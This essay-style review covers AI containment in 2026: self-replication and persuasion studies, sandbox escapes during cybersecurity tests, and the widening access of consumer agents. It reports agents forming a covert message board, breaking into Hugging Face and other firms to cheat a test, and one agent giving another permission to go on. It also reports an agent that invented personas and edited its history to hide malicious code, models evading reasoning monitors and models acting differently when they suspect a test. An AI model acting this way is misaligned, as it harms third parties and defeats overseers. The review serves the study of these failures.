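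In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) have since tested whether models can carry out the steps needed to spread across cheap internet-connected household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

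A small model spreading this way might double its numbers only every few days, but nobody could stop it by closing an account or switching off one data centre. Much of the policy on access to computing infrastructure assumes that serious computing happens in a few large places. If this forecast is right, that assumption would fail first for small models. These models are less capable, so the harm each copy could do is limited. Like RepliBench, the tests measure ability and do not show that a model would try to spread.

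Earning money in the real world seems much harder than passing a test. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a deployment of long-running agents that their developers hoped would eventually cover their own costs. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a short book of essays that one of the agents had compiled, the first money any of them had earned outside an assigned task. The developers were still subsidising the running costs. One small project can't show what stronger agents could earn, but $5 in nearly three months is a reason to be cautious about a 60% success rate in a simplified environment.

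### Moving people with text

Yudkowsky's box games had very few players, and a person played the AI. Researchers have since run large experiments with actual AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In each conversation, a participant exchanged written messages with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which it was.

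In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

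That makes the AI more than three times as effective. The multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is more certain. But persuading someone to give up pennies from a bonus they have just received is much easier than persuading them to hand over savings or break a rule at work.

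In the other three experiments, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy issues. The AI systems beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Debaters who then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies still lost, by 4.1 points.

The AI had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

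This is a rare experimental result in favour of an access limit on text. Limiting how much an AI could say reduced its influence, which resembles Lampson's fallback of limiting how much a program could leak. The limit worked by restricting information, cutting the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. However, the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and many useful tasks need answers longer than 50 words.

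The total number of claims a persuader made was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader gave them inaccurate information. A human reader is therefore a weak safeguard against a fluent system that is wrong, which matters for the nurse and the engineer who act on a model's advice.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But fading doesn't reverse donations already made, so it is little comfort where one decision is enough to do the harm.

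Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

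Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They added an economics news story and topic suggestions to the service, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since people whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument more often and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to persuading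 someone. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Both papers found that one sustained conversation can be highly persuasive, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. Velez and colleagues add that people seldom have such conversations with a chatbot on their own. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, which seems right for a company that secretly adjusts a general-purpose chatbot. But their study may also understate the danger, because the chatbot followed a deliberately restrained instruction, nobody had trained it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study.

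Who starts the conversation matters a great deal for containment. Someone who supervises a confined AI has to read what it writes, and an agent with an email account can write first. The bottleneck that protected the chatbot's users is therefore largely absent, which makes the results for sustained conversation more relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could persuade its auditors. Neither experiment tested trained staff who had been told to refuse, either individually or as a committee.

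### From a staged test to a rate of harm

Siren uses the same scenarios for every model, so it works well for comparing models or safeguards, but it is much less useful for estimating how often agents escape sandboxes at work. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic urges caution about frequencies from a different set of audits, because its researchers were looking for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. Such a rate may be high because the researchers searched skilfully, or low because they missed the right scenario.

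A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits in which Anthropic looked for signs of this inside its models. In 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. These were general audits and not Siren, but they make it harder to treat the newest models' low misuse rates as a forecast of behaviour in real use. A model could be more careful during a test because it suspects one, or less careful because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

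Even if a model behaved identically in experiments and in real use, the experiments would not show how often real sandboxes are faulty, because the experimenters built the gaps themselves. The number of incidents depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 combines a faulty sandbox with something tempting outside it. If agents reach outside in 25% of those 100 tasks and misuse what they find in 1%, the company has 25 excursions and one case of misuse a day. If one task in 100 is like this, the same agents produce 2,500 excursions and 100 cases of misuse a day.

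## The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations that run the most capable models found faults in their own sandboxes. Their published accounts go beyond any staged test because the agents entered the systems of real companies that had not consented. Like case reports in medicine, the accounts can establish that such failures happen and in what circumstances, but they are very little help in estimating how often real sandboxes are faulty, which nobody knows.

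### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest case began while OpenAI was training several research models in May and June 2026. It did not intend to release these models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the limits it placed on agents during training. The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no authorised internet access, and OpenAI intended most agents to work alone. They could install software only through a service inside OpenAI's own network.

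In its longer technical report, OpenAI traces the first sign to May 8. A training task required an agent to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach from its sandbox. The agent tried to get out of the sandbox and failed. On May 12 another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note asking any agent that had the file to share it. Agents that found such notes added their own, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not intended. By May 26 some agents were reaching the internet.

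Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. Nobody stopped the agents, and the leaders of the later security response either did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant. A monitoring tool issued a second warning on June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator powers over the software service. The staff on call correctly traced the alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

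On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents were back on the internet with a new board.

In ExploitGym, the test behind the break-in, a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it applies to released models, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

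Between July 11 and July 13, the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 servers, gained the equivalent of administrator control over a cluster of machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) counts 17,613 actions by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report. Fortune (2026) had earlier quoted the company's first estimate of "tens of thousands".

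Hugging Face itself detected the intruder, cut off its access on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert went off at OpenAI because agents had been moving through its own research systems, where they gained administrator control of a cluster. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. The alert that led OpenAI to shut the test down came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, with a gap of about three days in early July.

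The incident also affected other companies' customers. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

The agents did all this to cheat on a test, ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Most of the agents involved already had the right answer before they attacked Hugging Face, but they kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how a model found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents left the board after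 describing the activity there as unethical. Another paused over the same concern but went ahead after a different agent posted permission.

OpenAI largely decided for itself how to answer for the incident. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also brought in outside investigators, put its largest planned training run on hold, and published a detailed account in August. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

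OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour. But Alderson, a blogger who had written about badly configured agent sandboxes in January, points out that METR's review was narrow. METR had six days on site, and its terms excluded the questions a victim would most want an outsider to answer: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

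The defence of Hugging Face complicates the case for nonproliferation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-source model ended up helping the defence. A policy that kept capable models in few hands might have left Hugging Face worse off, since the attacking models were already inside a company that such a policy would trust.

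### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 test runs from its own records on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

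All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. The tests were supposed to contain Claude by giving it no internet connection, and the prompts told Claude it had none. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it reached | How the model behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
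| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name, including credentials and a database, from which it deleted records | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran its malicious software package, and a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company's online application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

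Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody stopped a run while it was happening, although the public software registry automatically removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations in the first disclosure, and neither had noticed anything. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months. Mythos 5 also tried and failed to get money for a phone number during its run, which fits the evidence that agents have more trouble getting money in the real world than in simplified tests.

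Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of a problem and told the affected organisations four days later. Although Irregular had built the test environments, Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That position is generous and voluntary, and it concerns repairs to the testing process rather than compensation.

In July Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been misinformed about where it was. By September it had withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes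 the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had stopped unprompted, which looked like a success, but it carried on in most of the re-runs, so the company whose system it had entered was partly lucky that it stopped.

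Google's case seems to have been milder. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions that Google got its Gemini model to attack some websites, but describes the attack as only "gently savaging" them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. They took 19 such actions in total. Mythos 5, used in 43 of the runs, was responsible for 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in a single run.

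AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Its one firm limit was a sandbox that separated the agents from its other systems. The sandbox held, but no agent tried to break it, so the incident is weak evidence about how strong sandboxes are. It is better evidence about what a capable agent may do with access that its operators gave it for another purpose, in this case downloading tools.

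In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which provided some of the containment that AISI's arrangements had not.

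The activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others who were affected. It also said that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. Staff who want internet access for a test now have to justify it.

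Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training did not need such instructions. Anthropic's Siren experiment suggests that the instructions would have helped considerably. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

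AISI could not say at first whether the agent knew that it was dealing with a real person. In October, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. Anthropic's study of its own Mythos 5 case suggests that simple ignorance is a poor explanation. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from that run one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answers. Anthropic's case came from a different test, so it is only weak evidence about what happened in AISI's.

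When Anthropic simulated its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show how they would treat a target they believed to be real.

The improvement does not extend to every company's models either. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In OpenAI's own alignment tests, however, Astra broke safety and security rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, since a model may follow most restrictions better and still carry out one kind of attack more often.

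### Poor engineering or a structural limit

Those who blame configuration have a strong case. In Anthropic's four incidents the barrier was missing, and Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. AISI allowed internet access on purpose. Of the cases described here in detail, only in OpenAI's did agents get past a restriction that was in place.

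People had several chances to stop the break-in at Hugging Face. Alderson argues that the most important control on June 27 "worked perfectly", because the alert fired and the responders understood what they were seeing, but the test continued. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the software service in July without fixing a flaw in the service's operating system that had been public for weeks. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

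Alderson thinks the trouble comes from AI companies being used to safety measures that work most of the time and to improving the percentage. A security engineer regards a patch that works 99.99% of the time as a remaining hole, because an agent that can try thousands of times will find the other 0.01%. Alderson considers it obvious that cybersecurity tests should run only on machines with no internet access, but had not seen either company commit to this. Anthropic has come fairly close. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to seal their sandboxes by default, except for the connection to the model, and to verify the seal before each test, though it still allows exceptions.

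Some evidence also suggests that good sandboxes can contain models. Anthropic scanned recent tests it had run inside its own sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources, though models did use various configuration mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Irregular knows the subject, but it also built the environments in which Anthropic's four incidents took place.

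The security writer Bruce Schneier is harder to place in this dispute. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says "It won't work" of virtual machines, the simulated computers that many people use as sandboxes. He quotes a researcher who tested an off-the-shelf virtual machine against a model with strong hacking skills, and the model escaped repeatedly. According to a passage that a reader reproduces in the comments, the researcher also tried a virtual machine designed for security, with much less code exposed to attack, and the model crashed it but did not escape. Several other readers add that virtual machines were never meant to be security barriers, and that anyone serious about isolation should use a separate computer. On that evidence, the escapes happened because a popular product was used for the wrong job, not because of a structural limit on containment.

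Supporters of the structural reading can point out that OpenAI said it had tested and validated its sandbox, yet the agents got through using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. A better checklist would not have included those flaws. OpenAI then closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found others within days. It could have removed the software service altogether, as it later did, but the service supplied software the agents needed for their work. Bostrom described the same difficulty, on a much larger scale, with keeping an AI in a sealed box.

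More capable models also seem able to reach harder targets. OpenAI reports that Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control, and that the model meets the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI and Irregular are probably using "hardened" for different standards; otherwise, their results would be hard to reconcile. The excursions also continued after the summer's repairs. Green notes that in late September OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with a remote chatbot.

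Better monitoring is the usual response to containment failures, but it may have the same weakness. When Anthropic ran its new monitors over the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors, mostly in tests where researchers had told the models to try.

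Both readings can be true of what happened in 2026, but they differ on whether the same standard of engineering will give less protection as models improve. AISI's experience is the best evidence that it will. Open internet access had been common practice in such tests, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The arrangement stayed roughly the same while the models changed, and in July 2026 a practice that had been tolerable looked negligent. However, this is a single before-and-after comparison, and nobody has measured how often the earlier models misbehaved under the same arrangement.

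Engineering can improve too, and after July it improved quickly. The engineering reading will prove right if well-isolated sandboxes keep containing models much stronger than those of 2026, and wrong if they start to fail about as often as poorly isolated ones. A few months of results are not enough to tell. So far, the engineering reading explains more of the damage, because in nearly every case a known precaution would have prevented or shortened it.

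A problem that better practice would fix can still persist for years in a competitive industry if nobody outside the company can insist on that practice. Known precautions take time, and the people who skip them usually have a reason. OpenAI says its new controls significantly hinder its research and delay frontier work. On June 27, a competent person looked at the evidence and let the test continue.

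### What the public cases leave out

Nearly all of these failures happened before release or in versions of models that the public could not use. The testers told the agents to break into something and removed the filters that ordinary customers get. OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure in such a test by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how an office agent that books hotel rooms would behave. But rules that begin at public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which is a reason to cover use inside laboratories as well.

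The rates differ so much that quoting only one would mislead. The three incidents in Anthropic's first disclosure came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's figure is 10 in 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic counted every run it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas AISI's figure comes from a single hard challenge with internet access deliberately allowed. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

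The public also hears only about incidents that somebody looked for, found and chose to disclose. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had made an announcement. It later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing as severe beyond the same four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale. It also reports that, in the week OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice of such incidents, outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

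This selection makes the typical failure look worse than it is, because only the dramatic cases get published. It also makes failures look rarer than they are. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, and a developer that keeps poor records, or prefers not to search them, will have nothing to report.

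## Why the access of deployed agents keeps widening

Companies publish few incidents from ordinary use, but they do report how much access they and their customers give to agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May that access was routine, and Anthropic says its developers were more productive for it. The people in charge of the limit loosened it, without any agent breaking out, because they wanted the work an agent could do with more access.

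### Fewer failures, larger losses

Anthropic splits the risk of using an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, called the blast radius. It says better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, while the blast radius only grows as agents gain capabilities and access. Whether the total risk has risen or fallen depends on which has changed more, and Anthropic doesn't quantify either change.

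Suppose a company's agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and each mistake costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10 per task. A year later the agent is ten times as reliable, so the company gives it wider access, and a serious mistake now costs $200,000. The expected loss has doubled to $20 per task, even though the agent now makes a serious mistake in only one task out of 10,000.

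The company's managers would find this hard to notice. They used to see about one failure a year, and now they should expect one a decade, so any given year has about a 90% chance of passing without one. Someone who judges the agent by its record would probably conclude that it deserves even more access.

The company still gains overall from doubling its expected loss if the wider access makes each task worth $50 more. Anthropic reasons in roughly this way. It argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, companies give up more by not using them, until adoption becomes the better choice, provided that engineers can limit the damage the agents can do. The same reasoning can also favour withholding a model, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too risky to release in April 2026.

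The arithmetic is crude, though, because most failures do less damage than the blast radius allows. An average also doesn't show whether the losses are many small ones or one large one, which matters to a company that could survive ten losses of $10,000 but not one of $200,000. And the company's calculation leaves out losses to outsiders, like the hotel with the cancelled rooms.

### Approval fatigue

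An obvious safeguard for an agent with wide access is to make it ask before it acts, but this depends on people considering each request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally needed the user's permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

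The 93% figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. A better measure of attention would be how often users approve requests they ought to refuse. Anthropic's other usage data fit the fatigue explanation but complicate it. Experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often in the middle of a task. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble, which may be a sensible way to supervise a capable agent. But this works only if they notice the trouble, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

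Techlicious, a consumer technology site, applies the same figure to personal agents. It argues that someone who uses an agent to escape busywork will naturally click through its requests without reading them. This is plausible, but the figure comes from software developers, who may see dozens of technical requests in a morning. A shopper who approves a $200 purchase a few times a month can at least see the price. Fatigue is probably a bigger problem for email than for purchases, because email requests are frequent and each one looks trivial.

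An approval step can therefore weaken with use. Even if nobody changes the agent's formal permissions, its actual access can move closer to whatever it requests.

### Agents that read the bank statement and do the shopping

Consumer agents have gained access to money in stages. OpenAI's 2025 agent asked for permission before buying anything online, and Sherwood News reported that OpenAI had trained it, for the time being, to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. In May 2026, OpenAI let some subscribers connect their bank accounts, credit cards and investments to ChatGPT. The connection service covers more than 12,000 financial institutions, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*. The feature displays a person's spending, which is much less dangerous than being able to move the money. In June, OpenAI and the card network Visa announced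 a system that would eventually let agents pay without the user checking out by hand each time.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September. Depending on which accounts the user connects, they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and made them available in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI said it had made Dots more reliable since the launch. It had also made them cheaper to run, as one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The high price had kept the number of users down, although nobody designed it as a safety measure, and such limits disappear as computing gets cheaper.

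Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse, Meta's rival agent, in the six weeks after its release on September 8. A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200.

In the first week, Meta had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected. This is a rare public example of a spending limit being raised to meet demand. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not say how far the limits rose, and they may have applied to Muse's total spending rather than to individual customers' spending. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it will earn more if people let their agents buy more.

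Many shoppers are still wary of giving an AI agent the final say, even as payment companies race to shape AI shopping (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026). Meta's personal agent, Muse, asks for approval before sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) treats it as an open question whether ordinary people will give such an agent more and more access. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, thinks shoppers will gain confidence in agents by using them (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026). Mastercard has a commercial interest in that prediction, but it seems likely to be right, in which case wariness will slow the widening of access without stopping it. That confidence could be misplaced, because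 twenty good purchases in a row are poor evidence about the risk of a rare and expensive failure.

Businesses that agents deal with can impose limits too. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Resy has less reason to relax its limits because it gains little from an agent's convenience and bears some of the harm when agents flood it with bookings.

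### What payment networks require

When Visa and OpenAI announced their deal, Fortune (2026) reported that banks had worried about shopping agents because the customer could overspend, the agent could buy the wrong item, or the customer could deny having authorised the purchase. The card networks have responded with rules and products.

According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, as of April 2026 Visa's public rulebook requires agent transactions to use identity verification and a token, a code that stands in for the card number. Visa issues tokens specific to an agent, and its system can use a passkey on the customer's device to confirm that the customer gave the instruction to buy. Mastercard's public processing rules do not mention agents. Mastercard handles them through separate product programmes, so the parties to a disputed Mastercard purchase have to reason from rules written for other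 situations.

Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a system Visa is building with OpenAI in which users could set an optional spending cap, restrict the agent to certain merchants and require approvals. A customer who finds a cap annoying can presumably raise it. The bank that issued the card can also set limits, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*. Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, whose name echoes the know-your-customer checks that banks already carry out.

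All of this helps establish that the right person gave an instruction and that the right agent acted on it, but it does much less to establish that the agent did what the person meant. TinyFish, a vendor of agent software, repeats an example in its newsletter from lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent stays within every limit by booking a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. But the ticket is useless because the one-hour connection is too short for the passenger to clear customs and check the bags in again.

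TinyFish reads Visa's April rules as making cardholders responsible for a ticket their agent buys, as if they had bought it themselves. The payment processor Worldpay considers the split of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud. Both can be right, since a rule can assign the loss to the cardholder at first and still leave open whether the cardholder can recover it from the company behind the agent.

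Evidence is another obstacle. A chargeback, in which the bank reverses a card payment, depends on whether the cardholder authorised the transaction. TinyFish points out in another issue that resolving the flight case would require a record of what the customer asked for, how the agent interpreted it and why it chose that option. Visa's rules require that the cardholder define the payment instructions and that order confirmations be kept for 120 days, but the dispute process does not yet collect the agent's reasoning.

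In November a panel at a banking conference discussed the same gap. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, and a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a reason to prevent such purchases, but it wouldn't cover the flight, since the agent stayed within its instructions. Authorities have already had to set rules for dividing losses from bank fraud, and they may have to do the same here.

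If ten million people each made one $200 purchase a month through an agent, and one purchase in 1,000 was useless, the loss would be $2 million a month. Each of the 10,000 people affected would lose $200, and hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over that amount. Meta and Stripe cover some of these losses voluntarily. Muse purchases through Stripe's Link service come with free returns and a return guarantee on eligible items, which would help a buyer whose agent ordered the wrong shoes.

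### The argument from competition

Vinge predicted in 1993 that competition would favour the less restricted machine. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a fuller version of the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that sceptics used to say nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Their answer then, like Bostrom's, was that a sealed AI would be useless.

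They now think developments have made the debate outdated. An AI that can read your email and search the web earns more than one that cannot, so companies connect it to everything they can. This produces far too many interactions for people to monitor. They argue that a company that held back would lose to "a more reckless actor", whose AI would then shape the future. The argument holds even if nobody is malicious or careless about their own product, as long as customers prefer the more useful agent and at least one company is willing to sell it.

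The consumer market fits the argument from competition quite well. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse. Such a product takes longer than that to build, so the timing shows rivalry more than imitation. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) also reports that the launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a newer model over safety concerns. A company in a competitive market can evidently hold back a new model while giving an existing one wider access, and competition doesn't explain why it would hold one back.

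Anthropic's account suggests that access may instead widen because safeguards improve, in which case widening it isn't necessarily reckless. Competition and better safeguards would both lead to more access over time, so the widening alone can't show which explanation is right. Evidence on losses could, because losses should stay flat if safeguards are keeping up and rise if competition is widening access faster than safeguards improve. Companies have published very little of this evidence.

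Experts anticipated the problem before most of these products existed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 303 specialists to assess 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks, and 76 completed it. One option was to restrict risky capabilities of deployed models, such as carrying out long tasks, setting their own sub-goals or browsing the web. Multiple experts thought this could be effective, particularly against attacks on critical infrastructure and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

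Several respondents doubted that the restrictions would work in practice. They cited economic incentives and the difficulty of isolating one capability from the rest. Some thought skilled programmers could get around the limits or that development would move underground. Yet for each of the 27 measures, at least 91% of respondents accepted that it was technically feasible. Much of the doubt was about whether anyone would keep the restrictions in place.

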